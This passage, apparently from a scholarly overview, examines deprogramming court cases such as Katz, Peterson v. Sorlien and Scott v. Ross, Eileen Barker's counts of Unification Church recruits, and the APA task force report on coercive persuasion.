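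| Isolation and guilt | Recruits had no time alone and learned to blame doubts on their own failings | Nobody had restrained them, and one had left for four days to think before returning |
| Impaired judgement | A psychiatrist and a psychologist found symptoms of coercive persuasion | A psychologist gave three tests that he said would show prisoner-of-war symptoms, and found none |

The judges did not name the parents' psychologist, but her background in research on returned prisoners matches Singer's. She based her opinion on the parents' accounts, a joint examination, her interviews with 40 to 50 former Unificationists, and drawings she asked the five members to make. She said the drawings resembled those of prisoners subjected to coercive persuasion, but acknowledged that the symptoms fitted no category in the standard diagnostic manual. The psychiatrist had spent about an hour and a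 quarter with each member. Both experts had heard the parents' view before forming their own, and neither made a blind comparison between the five and equally tired young people, such as seminary students.

The trial judge granted the conservatorship orders on 24 March 1977. He called the love between parent and child "the very essence of life" and made no findings of fact. The orders let the parents choose where their children would live, even outside California. Within days the appeal court forbade any attempt to change the members' beliefs while it considered the case. Even so, Barbara Underwood had renounced her lawyers and consented to the conservatorship by 31 March, and Leslie Brown and Jacqueline Katz had done the same by 11 April. Underwood's former lawyers told the court that they could not establish whether she had acted freely.

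The appeal court set aside the orders for the remaining two, John Hovard and Jan Kaplan, and awarded costs but no damages. It conceded that the parents' testimony, if believed, supported a finding of coercive persuasion. But it held that the statute was too vague to apply "in the world of ideas", where advertising and salesmanship expose everyone to artful persons. It also held that the state could not take away an adult's liberty for treatment unless the person was gravely disabled, meaning unable to provide for food, clothing or shelter. A lower standard, it said, would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control". The judges added that a court cannot decide whether faith or coercive persuasion changed someone's life without judging the faith. The legislature had already narrowed the statute, effective July 1977. New York's legislature passed bills allowing similar orders in 1980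 and 1981, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed both.

### Peterson v. Sorlien

*Katz* limited the court orders parents could get before a deprogramming, but the parents in the Minnesota Supreme Court case *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980) had not sought one. Susan Jungclaus Peterson, a 21-year-old student who had finished second in her high school class, had joined The Way, a group that sold taped courses on its teaching. Her grades fell, and she sold the car her father had given her so that she could help pay her contributions. On 24 May 1976 her father collected her from college and drove her to a house in Minneapolis where a deprogrammer, Kathy Mills, was waiting.

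For about two days she lay curled up with her fingers in her ears and cried, and at one point she screamed and struck out at her father. By the third day she was friendly. She went roller-skating and played softball in sight of two police officers. She then flew to Ohio, where an FBI agent asked whether she was safe, and she spoke daily by telephone with her fiancé, who was in The Way. On 9 June, after sixteen days, her parents asked her to sign a release from liability. She refused, walked outside, stopped a police car, went back to her fiancé and the group, and then sued.

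The jury cleared her parents and the others of false imprisonment. It found Mills and the owner of the house, Veronica Morgel, liable for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, and awarded $1 in compensation against each, plus punitive damages of $6,000 against Mills and $4,000 against Morgel. The Supreme Court affirmed. Chief Justice Sheran reasoned that she had stayed willingly for at least thirteen days. He wrote that the group's methods might have impaired her ability to consent during the first three days, that she afterwards seemed "like her old self", and that her later assent defeated her claim for those days. He held that when parents reasonably believe an adult child's judgement is impaired and the child "at some juncture assents", restricting the child's movements is not false imprisonment. He added that the court did not endorse self-help as the preferred course.

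It is hard to say which of her decisions should count. She had joined The Way, refused the deprogrammers, gone along with them for thirteen days, and finally returned to the group. The majority treated only the thirteen days as an expression of her real will, and it inferred that her will had returned because she behaved as her parents remembered. Her return to the group was equally good evidence of her will, since by then she had heard the case against The Way at length and had been living outside it.

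Justice Wahl, dissenting, pointed to unrebutted evidence that the plaintiff was kicking and screaming when her father took her to the basement, and argued that good faith does not excuse imprisonment. Justice Otis wrote that the rule let a parent or a stranger decide, without a professional opinion, that someone's judgement had failed. He added that the captive's "assent" might be a surrender to exhaustion. In *Eilers v. Coy* (1984), a man held in 1982 had only pretended to go along, and a federal district judge in Minnesota ruled that his apparent consent was no defence to false imprisonment.

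### Scott v. Ross and the end of the Cult Awareness Network

Jason Scott was 18 and belonged to a Pentecostal church near Seattle that his mother had left. She called a hotline, and Shirley Landa, a volunteer for the Cult Awareness Network, referred her to the deprogrammer Rick Ross. Ross worked first on Scott's two younger brothers, who gave up their beliefs after several days. In January 1991 Ross's associates seized Scott, handcuffed him, gagged him with duct tape and drove him to a beach house with straps across the windows. Scott testified that his captors verbally attacked his pastor, his girlfriend and his religion for five days. After four days he faked tears and remorse. When his captors took him out to a celebratory dinner, he slipped away and called the police.

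A criminal jury acquitted Ross of unlawful imprisonment, and two associates pleaded guilty to coercion. In the civil case, a federal jury on 29 September 1995 found Ross, the two associates and the Cult Awareness Network liable for conspiring to violate Scott's civil rights. It awarded $875,000 in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.5 million against Ross, $250,000 against each associate and $1 million against the network. *Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (The Seattle Times, 1999) gives the network's total share as $1,087,500, which is consistent with its bearing a tenth of the compensation. *The Crisis of the U.S. Anti-Cult Movement*, from CESNUR, a research centre that opposes the anti-cult movement, gives the network's debt as the full $875,000 plus the $1 million.

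An appeal panel upheld the award by two to one on 8 April 1998. The courts had found that the network's volunteers routinely referred callers to deprogrammers. In August the full court declined to rehear the case. Seven judges protested, writing that the network, which had four paid employees, neither knew of the referral nor approved what followed. Judge Alex Kozinski called the result "a great leap backwards" for free speech (Egelko, 1998, *7 appeals judges protest deprogramming ruling*). He was concerned that a group that speaks against new religions could lose everything because of one unpaid volunteer's actions. The Supreme Court let the judgment stand in March 1999.

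By then the network had declared bankruptcy, and a lawyer who belonged to the Church of Scientology had bought its name, logo and telephone number. Scott's own lawyer, Kendrick Moxon, was also a Scientologist, and Scientologists had been suing the network for years. The sociologist Stephen Kent's *The Globalization of Scientology* (1999) treats the purchase as Scientology's take-over of an opponent with international influence. Families who dialled the old number afterwards reached an organisation run by the network's former opponents. Scott told Christianity Today that the affair had done "unspeakable" things to his family. He later reconciled with his mother and settled with Ross for $5,000 and 200 hours of Ross's professional services. His lawyer at the time denied that the settlement vindicated Ross. Forcible deprogramming nearly ceased in North America after the verdict.

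### Toru Goto

Deprogramming continued in Japan. Toru Goto, a Unificationist in his early thirties, was taken into custody by his family in September 1995 and held until 10 February 2008. *Tokyo Court Rules in Favor of Unificationist Held Captive*, a press release from his own church, the Family Federation, reports that he was kept in a series of flats and was emaciated when released. In January 2014 the Tokyo District Court ordered his relatives and a deprogrammer, Takashi Miyamura, to pay him the equivalent of about $47,000.

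The Tokyo High Court went further on 13 November 2014. Fautré (2014), in *Kidnappers and deprogrammers to pay dozens of million yen*, reports that it ordered Goto's brother, sister and sister-in-law to pay 22 million yen (about 150,000 euros at his exchange rate), Miyamura to pay 11 million and an evangelical pastor, Yasutomo Matsunaga, to pay 4.4 million. The sums may overlap if the court held the defendants jointly liable. The judges called the confinement an "unlawful suppression of freedom of action", in the Family Federation's translation. FOREF, which campaigned for Goto, reports in *Final victory for Mr. Touru Goto* (2015) that Japan's Supreme Court dismissed the defendants' appeals on 29 September 2015.

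These accounts come from Goto's church and its allies, though the court judgments support the central facts. The case also bears on the theory behind deprogramming, which implies that if a group's environment sustains a belief that is not the person's own, removing the person from that environment should weaken the belief. Goto spent more than twelve years outside the church's control, among people trying to talk him out of his faith, and remained a Unificationist. Too little time away cannot explain why he kept his faith, but captivity can also harden people's beliefs, and one man's persistence cannot show how most members would respond.

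### Refusal now and thanks later

Deprogrammers overrode a person's current refusal on the ground that it was the group's and not the person's own. The nearest respectable comparison is with a delirious patient who refuses treatment and is grateful afterwards. But doctors can recognise delirium by signs that do not depend on whether the patient agrees with them, such as fever and confusion about the date. The experts in Katz had found no recognised illness, and much of their evidence of impairment concerned the members' attachment to the church.

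Some people were later grateful for their deprogramming. Barbara Underwood, one of the three who withdrew from Katz, wrote a book with her mother about her years in the church and her mother's fight to free her. David Molko, who with Tracy Leal sued the Unification Church after deprogrammers had persuaded them to leave it, later became a deprogrammer himself. The testimony of such people deserves weight because they knew both lives and could presumably have gone back. But if later gratitude proves that the abduction respected their real wishes, then a contented member's gratitude proves the same about recruitment, which defeats the parents' case.

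A supporter of deprogramming can answer that the deprogrammer's influence ends, while the group's continues for as long as the member stays. That suggests giving most weight to what people say after a long period away from both. By that standard, Underwood's testimony supports the parents and Peterson's return supports the group. But the abduction had to be justified beforehand, when nobody could have known which side either of them would take.

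The people who were grateful for being deprogrammed are also a selected group. Michael Langone, a psychologist at the American Family Foundation, surveyed parents in the early 1980s and found that a little over a third of the deprogrammings they reported had failed. If anything, this sample was likely to favour success, because the parents were in touch with an organisation that sympathised with them.

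### How the manner of leaving shapes former members' accounts

Several other studies had findings similar to those of Lewis's survey, which linked hostility to contact with the anti-cult movement. Trudy Solomon surveyed 100 former Unificationists for a paper published in 1981. Those who had more contact with the anti-cult movement, through deprogramming or the counselling that followed it, relied more on brainwashing and mind control to explain why they had joined. Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left controversial groups voluntarily. Looking back, 67 percent said they were wiser for the experience and 9 percent said the group had duped or brainwashed them.

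People who left through deprogramming describe brainwashing more often than people who left on their own. The obvious explanation is that deprogrammers taught them to. In Buford's last stage, the captive was to think as an opponent of the group, and the argument the captive heard centered on the idea that someone else had taken over their mind. Accepting that idea also gave former members the excuse that Richardson described, and left them little reason to sue over the deprogramming.

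Other explanations also fit these figures. Parents paid thousands of dollars and risked prison mainly when they thought a child was in serious trouble, so deprogrammers may have seen the worst cases. People who left on their own had shown that they could, so one would least expect them to report that the group had overpowered their will. Former members who had never been told about a group's recruiting methods might also underestimate how much those methods had affected them.

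Singer attributed former members' nightmares, trance states and indecision to the group. Lewis and David Bromley later analyzed Lewis's survey and found such symptoms most common among people who had been forcibly deprogrammed. They suggested that the manner of leaving caused much of the distress. Singer reported in 1979 that about three-quarters of the people in her discussion groups had left through conservatorships, so most of her evidence about what new religions did to people came from those whose parents had used the courts to remove them.

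Researchers could not settle the matter by randomly assigning members to abduction, counselling or no intervention. Comparing what the same people said before and after leaving would have been useful, because a diary kept inside the group cannot reflect what a deprogrammer said later. Researchers can also separate what former members say happened from how they interpret it. In Katz, former members who spoke of mind control and current members who denied it disagreed about almost everything concerning their own minds, but both said recruiters had invited them to dinner under another organisation's name.

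## Barker's study of Unification Church recruits and other counts of who joined, 1974 to 1989

Members and former members gave conflicting testimony, so some researchers turned to counting. They tried to follow everyone who came to a group, including people who left without joining, and to record how many joined and how many of the joiners were still there later. The Unification Church suited this work because it recruited through residential workshops, where an observer could list the guests on the first evening and later find out whether each had joined and stayed.

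### Lofland and Stark's seven conditions

Sociologists' best-known model of conversion had already come from a study of the same church. In the early 1960s John Lofland, a graduate student at Berkeley, lived with a small group of American members led by a missionary, Young Oon Kim. He saw that most of their attempts to win converts failed, and that the people who did join were mostly friends or relatives of members. He and Rodney Stark set out the model in a 1965 essay, "Becoming a World-Saver", which lists seven conditions for conversion.

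Three of the conditions concern the person before they meet the group. The future convert feels a lasting tension in life, is used to looking to religion for solutions, and has begun to think of themselves as a religious seeker. The other four concern the person's contact with the group. They meet it at a turning point, such as the end of college or the loss of a job. They form a close tie with a member, have weak ties to outsiders or lose the ones they had, and spend a great deal of time with the group. Lofland and Stark thought that without this last condition a person would profess the faith but not work for it.

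Snow and Phillips, in *The Lofland Stark Conversion Model*, say that Lofland and Stark's model treats each of its seven conditions as necessary and all seven together as sufficient. They compared the model with their knowledge of American converts to a Japanese Buddhist movement and found good support only for the close tie and the time spent with members. They distrusted the evidence of earlier tension because converts learn from a group to describe their old lives as unhappy. Greil and Rudy, in *What Have We Learned from Process Models*, compared ten case studies and also found that the recurring conditions were personal ties and intensive contact.

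The emphasis on friendship made conversion look ordinary, since people also take up politics and hobbies through their friends. But the loss of ties to outsiders is close to what parents called isolation. In *Religious Movements*, a review of the field, Barker (1986) notes that Theodore Long and Jeffrey Hadden had asked whether models of gradual social drift really differed from the brainwashing model, and had suggested that a better concept of socialisation might reconcile them. The friendship model also gave no rate of joining, because knowing that converts had friends in the group does not show how many people with friends there turned it down.

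### How Barker set up her test

Barker set out to find the rate at which people joined, using long interviews, stays in church centres and questionnaires. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists responses from 224 British members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend, all from 1978 and 1979. Barker also questioned people of similar age and background outside the movement. The church at first resisted giving her a full membership list, fearing that journalists or deprogrammers might get it. She accepted a list that gave every member's dates of birth and joining but left the names incomplete. She had planned a general book about the church, but the chapter on conversion grew into a book of its own, *The making of a Moonie* (1984).

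Comparing members with workshop guests who left without joining shows which traits are associated with joining. Comparing both groups with outsiders shows whether people who accept a workshop invitation are unusual to begin with. Data on applicants are especially valuable because applicants describe themselves before the workshop can influence their answers.

Guests usually began with a residential weekend and could go on to courses of seven and then 21 days. According to Barker, the church had nearly complete control of the surroundings. The weekend was cut off from the outside world, guests could rarely talk among themselves without a Unificationist present, and members were likely to accompany them even to the bathroom. Members also flattered guests. A 1984 review of the book in The Spectator quotes Barker's recollection that someone in Liverpool told her she had a beautiful nose, and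 that in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". The economist Laurence Iannaccone, summarising her findings in *The Market for Martyrs* (2006), writes that guests got enough sleep, that the lectures did not induce trances, and that people were free to leave. The workshops therefore had much of the isolation and constant company described in Singer's theory, but did not exhaust guests.

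Barker defined choice as requiring reflection in the present, memory of the past and imagination of possible futures. This definition gave her four things to compare: the individual, with their temperament, history and hopes; the workshop environment; and the two possible outcomes, joining the church or returning to ordinary life.

Her null hypothesis, meaning the claim that her data would have to overturn, was the popular one that the environment alone determined the outcome.

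In *Living the Divine Principle*, a 1978 paper on the British church, Barker had objected that people could always rescue the word "brainwashing" by redefining it as whatever results in membership. Nobody could then dispute that members were brainwashed, but the word would explain nothing. She granted that some readers would regard the line between conversion and brainwashing as an arbitrary point on a continuum. She avoided this difficulty with a null hypothesis that tested only the far end of the continuum.

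### From the workshop to membership two years later

Barker followed more than a thousand people who attended a residential workshop in the London area during 1979. About a tenth joined, and most of them left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator, drawing on Barker's book, reports that 10 percent of the guests joined for more than a week and 4 percent were full-time members two years later. Iannaccone reports that 5 percent were still members after one year. The table applies these percentages to a round 1,000 guests.

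| Stage | Share of guests | Number per 1,000 guests | Share of joiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended a two-day workshop | 100% | 1,000 | n/a |
| Joined for more than a week | 10% | 100 | 100% |
| Still full-time members after one year | 5% | 50 | 50% |
| Still full-time members after two years | 4% | 40 | 40% |

On these figures, the joining rate was 10 percent, and 40 percent of those who joined were still members two years later. Half of the joiners left within a year, and a fifth of the remainder left in the next. If the sources rounded to the nearest whole percentage, the second-year loss could have been anything from nothing to about a third of those remaining, but even a third would be less than the first-year loss.

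Many more people had dropped out before the workshop. Iannaccone reports that fewer than one in 200 of those who visited a church centre at least once were in the movement two years later. At that rate, the 40 remaining members would mean more than 8,000 visitors for every 1,000 workshop guests. The guests were therefore already the most interested fraction of the public, and nine in ten of them still did not join.

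The timing of the study, in 1979, may have affected the result. In November 1978 more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana, many by drinking cyanide on his orders. Barker cites a Gallup poll in which 98 percent of Americans had heard of the deaths. In a Washington survey in January 1979, a tenth of respondents claimed to have heard of a religious movement that the pollsters had invented, and more than a quarter disliked it. If Londoners were similarly nervous, the guests of 1979 may have been more wary than guests a few years earlier, which would lower the share who joined. But those still willing to spend a weekend with the church may also have been unusually open to it, which would have the opposite effect.

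The figure for two years later may also be too low because members had moved abroad. The church lost a long libel case against the Daily Mail in 1981, and according to an essay published by CESNUR, half of its full-time members left Britain that year. Barker's statement that most joiners left of their own accord suggests that she distinguished leaving the church from moving abroad for it. But if she missed as many members abroad as she found, the 4 percent would be 8. The retention rate would then double to 80 percent, meaning that most joiners stayed, though the finding that most guests never joined would hardly change.

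Other evidence makes an error of that size unlikely. When Barker said on the radio that there were fewer than 150 Unificationists in Britain, the chairman of the parents' group FAIR protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Barker replied that both figures could be right, because a movement with high turnover can recruit hundreds and stay small. Her figure of 150 must refer to a different date or a narrower kind of membership than her questionnaire, which 224 British members answered. In 1986 she estimated that the church had never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West at once, although 30,000 or more might have passed through during the 1970s. If both estimates are right, at least two-thirds of those people had left.

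Barker later found that most of the first cohort of children born to Unificationists had left their parents' religion by the time of her article about Amy, the hijacker. Yet the church had controlled these children's surroundings for far longer than any workshop did.

### Whether the joiners were easily led

Barker tested whether the church recruited people who were weak or highly suggestible, which could explain conversions without an irresistible technique. She compared joiners with the guests who went home, and both groups with the outside controls. Joiners were not found to be weak or highly suggestible. They were disproportionately white, middle-class and idealistic, and had often been looking for a religious answer to the world's problems.

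Barker also offered an explanation for why such people would agree to sell flowers on the street. Their parents had raised them to be idealistic and to achieve things. The church persuaded them that raising money and recruiting guests, whose results they could count, helped bring about the unseen Kingdom of Heaven. Once they believed this, long hours of fundraising were a rational way to pursue their goal. On this account, conversion left a person's values largely as they were and changed their beliefs about how to act on them, which counts against the charge that the church had replaced its members' values. But the new belief accounted for much of the change in their behavior, and they had acquired it from people who controlled what they heard all weekend.

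Barker cites several other studies, including Galanter's, that compared members or former members with the general population on psychological tests and found little sign that converts were abnormal. She reports that clinical psychologists such as S. M. Ash rejected those results because they believed in a recognisable "cult-induced psychopathology". The two sides were partly arguing about different times, since Ash's claim was about the effects of membership, and a group could harm people who were healthy when they joined.

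Explanations that lacked a comparison group tended to fit everyone. Barker cites a study that listed nine reasons young adults join, including a search for family, adolescent rebellion, a taste for adventure and dead-end jobs. She wrote that readers of such work might wonder why all young adults were not members. By the same reasoning, her finding about idealism matters only because the guests who went home and the outsiders were less idealistic.

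The finding does not rule out manipulation. Suggestible people are easily led on most subjects, but someone who sees through every salesman can still be susceptible to one message that matches their hopes. A recruiter who wanted to exploit people for a supposedly good cause would look for idealists. Under Barker's definition, a convert's earlier values are a sign that the convert chose to join, but a skilled recruiter would appeal to those same values. Her data are consistent with both choice and manipulation, and deciding between them depends on whether the recruiter was honest about the cause.

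### Other counts of joiners and leavers

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter's *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) is the closest American parallel. It studied 104 guests at the church's 21-day sequence of workshops. Of these, 74 left within the first two days and nine, just under 9 percent, eventually joined. Barker called his results remarkably similar to hers. In questionnaires given during the workshops, guests who left late in the sequence reported growing about as fond of the members as the joiners had, but feeling closer to people outside, which agrees with Lofland and Stark's condition about outside ties.

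Galanter's theory was that joining relieves distress, and that the relief ties people to the group. A reviewer of his later work complained in 1989 that he wrote as if coercion could only be physical, and thought he had trouble explaining the distress he had himself recorded. In Galanter's survey of 66 former church members, about a quarter had sought professional help for emotional problems after leaving, and two had been hospitalized.

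The Canadian psychiatrist Saul Levine reported the highest rate of leaving. In *Radical Departures* (1984), based on years of interviews with young people in many different groups and with their families, he wrote that more than nine in ten came home within two years. Barker describes his subjects as young people who wanted to get away from their parents but still sought the protection of a family. Levine's rate is well above Barker's 60 percent, and part of the difference may be that they started counting at different points. The 10 percent of guests Barker counted as joining excludes anyone who left within a week. If another 100 of her guests had moved in and left within days, the share of joiners gone after two years would have risen from 60 to 80 percent. Some of the groups Levine studied may also have kept a smaller share of their members than the Unification Church did.

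Frederick Bird and William Reimer instead surveyed people in Montreal for a 1982 article on participation in new religious and "para-religious" movements, and found that most of those who had ever taken part in such a movement had stopped. A survey of the public does not need a group's permission, and it reaches people who left without contacting a clinician, a parents' organisation or a sociologist. But the survey's category was broad. Barker separates groups that expect total commitment, such as the Unification Church, from human potential movements such as est and Transcendental Meditation, whose clients come for self-development. Someone who gives up meditating after a course has dropped out in the way that people drop out of evening classes. The drop-out rate is therefore good evidence that most interest in these movements was brief, but it doesn't show much about how easily a full-time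 member could leave a commune.

| Researcher | People counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Barker | More than 1,000 workshop guests, London area, 1979 | About 10% joined, and most of them left within two years |
| Galanter | 104 guests in a 21-day workshop sequence, United States | 9 joined |
| Levine | Young people who had joined many different groups | More than 90% came home within two years |
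| Bird and Reimer | People surveyed in Montreal | Most who had ever taken part had stopped |

The four counts have different denominators. Barker and Galanter studied people exposed to recruitment, so they could calculate what share joined. Levine studied people who had already joined, and Bird and Reimer studied the general public.

### What a low joining rate rules out

Barker concluded that the process could be resisted and reversed. She wrote that the workshop might have been necessary for conversion but was not sufficient. In a footnote, she added that it was not necessary either, because a few people had joined after reading the church's scripture, *Divine Principle*, without attending a workshop.

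Barker's findings answer the claim she had tested, which came from journalists, deprogrammers and parents' groups, but not the clinicians' more moderate theory. An essay published by CESNUR sums up that theory as the view that membership was non-consensual although formally voluntary.

A 10 percent joining rate is consistent with the workshop having been irresistible to some guests or to none. Every guest might have had roughly a one-in-ten chance of joining, depending on their mood, the weather and whom they sat next to. Or a tenth of the guests might have had some trait that made them almost certain to join, while the rest would not have joined in any case. Barker's comparison of joiners and non-joiners is better evidence on this question than her total. She found that certain backgrounds and hopes were more common among joiners, but nothing in her account suggests a trait that made joining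 certain.

The joining rate also depends on which guests are counted. If the method is supposed to take three weeks, people who left after two days weren't there long enough for it to work. Nine of the 104 guests in Galanter's study joined, which is 9 percent, but the rate rises to 30 percent if only the 30 who stayed beyond the first two days are counted. Those 30 had already decided to stay, so the higher rate may reflect their interest as much as any effect of the longer course. The 74 who left early are still evidence that people could leave.

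Measuring the workshop's effect would require knowing how many of the same guests would have joined without it. That number is surely close to zero, because hardly anyone in Britain joined the church. By that measure the workshop had an enormous effect on the 100 people in the table who joined. But a weekend introduction to any obscure society would have a similar effect, since people do not join what they know nothing about. Separating the church's methods from ordinary persuasion would require comparing the workshop with an equally long and friendly weekend at which the hosts said who they were and left the guests free to talk to each other, and none of these studies made that comparison.

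One student's account suggests that guests could resist more easily when they talked to one another. The student, from Columbia University, attended a seven-day workshop run by the church at Barrytown, New York, where he and four other guests began meeting secretly before dawn to smoke and compare impressions. After two more days they openly refused to go everywhere with an assigned companion, and as far as he knew none of the five joined. One of them had a psychotic episode on the sixth evening. When the student tried to leave, his hosts promised to call a taxi but did not, and then his backpack went missing. His story fits an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch that Barker cites, in which people often went along with a unanimous group's wrong answer but were far more likely to answer correctly when one other person did. If his story is typical, some of the 90 percent who did not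 join resisted by finding an ally, and the church's habit of keeping guests apart served to prevent such alliances.

The counts of leavers have a similar limit. They show that most people who joined could leave, but anyone who stayed because of what they would lose by leaving would be among the members still there after two years.

### Church cooperation, hospitality and self-report

Opponents also attacked the researchers. In *Cults in our Midst*, Singer and Lalich cite a 1989 news agency report that the Unification Church had funded Barker's book, and that Barker "freely admits" the church paid her expenses at 18 conferences in Europe, New York, the Caribbean, Korea and South America. They also quote a British member of parliament who said that academics who let themselves be manipulated into lending credence to a cult harm families all over the world.

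Barker says the Social Science Research Council, a public body, funded her research. She defended the conference expenses by saying that her university and the grants council had approved them and that they saved taxpayers money. She recalls that speakers at the first such conference she attended said exactly what they wanted and argued heatedly. She also pointed out that the other side had money at stake, since deprogrammers charged tens of thousands of dollars and expert witnesses such as Singer received large fees. She appeared in court both for and against the Unification Church and other groups.

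Barker's colleagues disagreed about the hospitality. In 1983 the journal Sociological Analysis devoted a special issue to whether scholars should attend conferences that the church sponsored. Barker lists James Beckford, Irving Horowitz and Thomas Robbins as arguing against it, for different reasons, and herself, Roy Wallis and Bryan Wilson as defending it. Robbins was a critic of the brainwashing theory, so scholars could object to the hospitality without wanting different findings. Two of the three publications that Field lists for her survey came from publishers connected with the movement, Rose of Sharon Press and Paragon House. Basil Blackwell, an independent British publisher, published the main book.

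Free travel is more likely to affect an author's tone than their count of who joined. The church's control of access is a greater concern, because Barker depended on the church to learn who had attended and who had become a member. To falsify the counts, though, the church would have had to hide members from Barker, who had a list of joining dates and repeatedly moved into its centres. Galanter also worked inside the church's workshops, so his similar result is only partly independent.

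The counts depend very little on what members said about themselves, but the findings about character rest heavily on it because they come from questionnaires and interviews. Barker acknowledges that most people's accounts of their conversions become more selective over time. A Unificationist who says he joined to improve the world may be repeating what the church taught him to value. Answers from applicants and from guests who went home help here, because neither group had spent months learning the church's way of describing a life.

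Barker's presence may also have changed what she saw. She writes that members talked to her about things they could not discuss with other members, who might feel obliged to report doubts, or with outsiders, whom the church regarded as satanic. This made her interviews franker and may also have made life in the centres a little easier while she was there. Hosts might also have put less pressure on guests when they knew a sociologist was in the room. But she counted guests from workshops held throughout 1979, and she can hardly have sat in on all of them.

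Critics had a stronger argument when they pointed out that recruitment in California differed from recruitment in London. Many American parents who organised against the church had children who had been through its camp at Boonville, north of San Francisco, where recruiters worked more systematically and successfully than in London. Some British members reportedly thought their American counterparts were fanatics. Barker had seen recruitment in the San Francisco area, but her figures come from the London workshops. Galanter's count shows that low joining rates also occurred in the United States, though one set of American workshops cannot represent them all.

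Barker's 1986 review supports the critics on this point. She argued that movements differed more than most people recognised and that the field needed more comparative research. The same could apply to branches of a single church. If Boonville had recruited 30% of its guests, three times London's rate, most would still have gone home, and the claim of an irresistible technique would still be false. But researchers would have had to explain what the camp was doing that London was not.

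## What the American Psychological Association rejected, 1983 to 1994

In February 1987, a written argument submitted to the California Supreme Court in the name of the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, cited Barker's figures. Three months later, one of the APA's boards refused to accept a report on manipulative persuasion by a task force under Margaret Singer. People who reject the brainwashing theory have often described these events as a scientific verdict against it. Massimo Introvigne, the director of CESNUR, said on Italian radio in December 1997 that the APA had declared brainwashing nonexistent. Amitrani and Di Marzio spent two months searching for the document behind this and similar statements, which they collected in *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association* (2000).

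In a memo, the APA's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology, here called the responsibility board, turned down one report and added that it did not know enough to take a position. The confusion about this decision comes partly from treating the responsibility board and the APA's Board of Directors as one body. The responsibility board had set up the task force that produced the report and had to judge it. The Board of Directors ran the association and decided whether it should join court cases.

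| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 July 1983 | An official of the responsibility board proposes the task force |
| 31 October to 2 November 1986 | The responsibility board receives the report |
| 8 December 1986 | The APA's lawyer, Donald Bersoff, asks whether it wants to join the Molko case |
| 5 February 1987 | The directors vote to join |
| 10 February 1987 | The APA and 23 scholars file a brief against Singer's theory |
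| 18 February and 2 March 1987 | Two outside reviewers write harsh reviews of the report |
| 24 March 1987 | The APA asks the court to let it withdraw from the brief |
| 11 May 1987 | The responsibility board refuses the report |

Parties to the dispute put most of these papers online. CESNUR hosts the task force's report, the brief and the memo of May 1987. Melton, who signed the brief, wrote *Brainwashing and the Cults* to introduce an anthology of such documents that he edited with Introvigne. CESNUR's *Expert Opinion* acknowledges that some of its writers were active in the "cult wars". On the other side, Rick Ross's Cult Education Institute hosts a memo of December 1986. Amitrani and Di Marzio led the Rome branch of a Catholic group that studies sects, and their article appeared in a journal of the American Family Foundation, whose executive director, Michael Langone, had served on the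 task force. The texts themselves seem reliable, since CESNUR's copy of the May memo includes the sentence most damaging to Introvigne's case, and Introvigne himself quotes from the December memo.

### The task force's report

The official who proposed the task force in 1983 wrote that psychologists had never examined "coercive persuasion" as closely as other psychological techniques. He said the Unification Church, the Church of Scientology and two commercial self-improvement courses, est and Lifespring, used it. He took for granted much of what the two sides were disputing, and asked when such techniques were acceptable and whether some people needed protection from them. Singer chaired the six-member group. Introvigne says Singer recruited most of the other members, who included Langone and the psychiatrist Louis Jolyon West.

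Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986), in *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*, began by arguing that people are freer the more options they have. On this account, people can lose freedom without being forced if others remove or hide their options or mislead them about what the options involve. They can then make uninformed and harmful decisions while believing that the decisions are voluntary and good for them. This is close to what Merylee Kreshour's mother had alleged, but it doesn't require anyone to have taken control of another person's will.

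The task force defined a "totalist" cult as a group that is excessively devoted to some person, idea or thing and uses unethically manipulative techniques to advance its leaders' goals, to the actual or possible harm of members, their families or the community. The techniques included isolating members from family and friends, debilitating them, applying group pressure, controlling information, and encouraging dependence on the group and fear of leaving it. Singer and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 3,000 cultic groups and that at least ten million Americans had been involved in one, if only briefly, over the previous 15 years.

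The report also covered groups that were not religious. One of its main examples was the Center for Feeling Therapy in Los Angeles, where about 350 patients lived near one another under their therapists' direction. The state alleged that therapists beat patients who wanted to leave, and made a man who hoped to return to college sleep in a crib and eat baby food for eight weeks. More than 100 former patients filed complaints, and civil cases had already settled for more than $6 million. This part of the report rested on legal proceedings with many complainants. But the alleged beatings were ordinary coercion, so they show little about groups that do not beat their members.

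The strongest figures on religious groups concerned deaths. The Centers for Disease Control had found that women in the Faith Assembly, a church in Indiana, died in connection with childbirth at 100 times the state's average rate, and that babies died around birth at three times the average. This is the kind of comparison with outsiders that Barker asked for. But it measures the danger of living by the group's teachings, not how the group persuaded people to accept them.

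The task force acknowledged that its evidence of psychological harm came only from clinical reports and small surveys. It wrote that no reliable data existed for comparing harm in cults with harm in mainstream society, and that all the studies had serious flaws, whether their subjects were patients seeking help or volunteers from groups that had courted academics. It thought an in-depth study of ten to fifteen randomly chosen groups would allow reasonably confident generalisations. It also wanted to replace the question "Are cultists brainwashed?" with how far a particular group's techniques had harmed a particular person, and how far the group misused them. It said the only confident conclusion from the research was that many kinds of people join many kinds of groups for many reasons, with different effects. In the same paragraph, however, it asserted that considerable numbers join largely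 because they are vulnerable to the techniques, and that "a significant percentage" of members is clearly harmed.

The report's most original idea was a continuum of influence, which ran from reflection and clarification at one end to physical restraint and forced public confession at the other. Researchers could profile a setting, such as a three-day Unification Church workshop at Boonville, by placing each interaction there on the continuum. Singer and colleagues then classified influence by both its method and whom it was meant to benefit.

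| | The influencer respects the other person's choice | The influencer aims at compliance |
|---|---|---|
| For the influencer's ends | Inspirational | Exploitative |
| For the other person's good | Self-development | Caretaker |

The task force considered exploitative influence almost always wrong. It accepted caretaker influence over a young child but not over a reasonably well-functioning adult in psychotherapy. Forcible deprogramming is a form of caretaker influence, so by the task force's own standard it is wrong unless the convert cannot make responsible choices, which parents had found very hard to prove in Katz.

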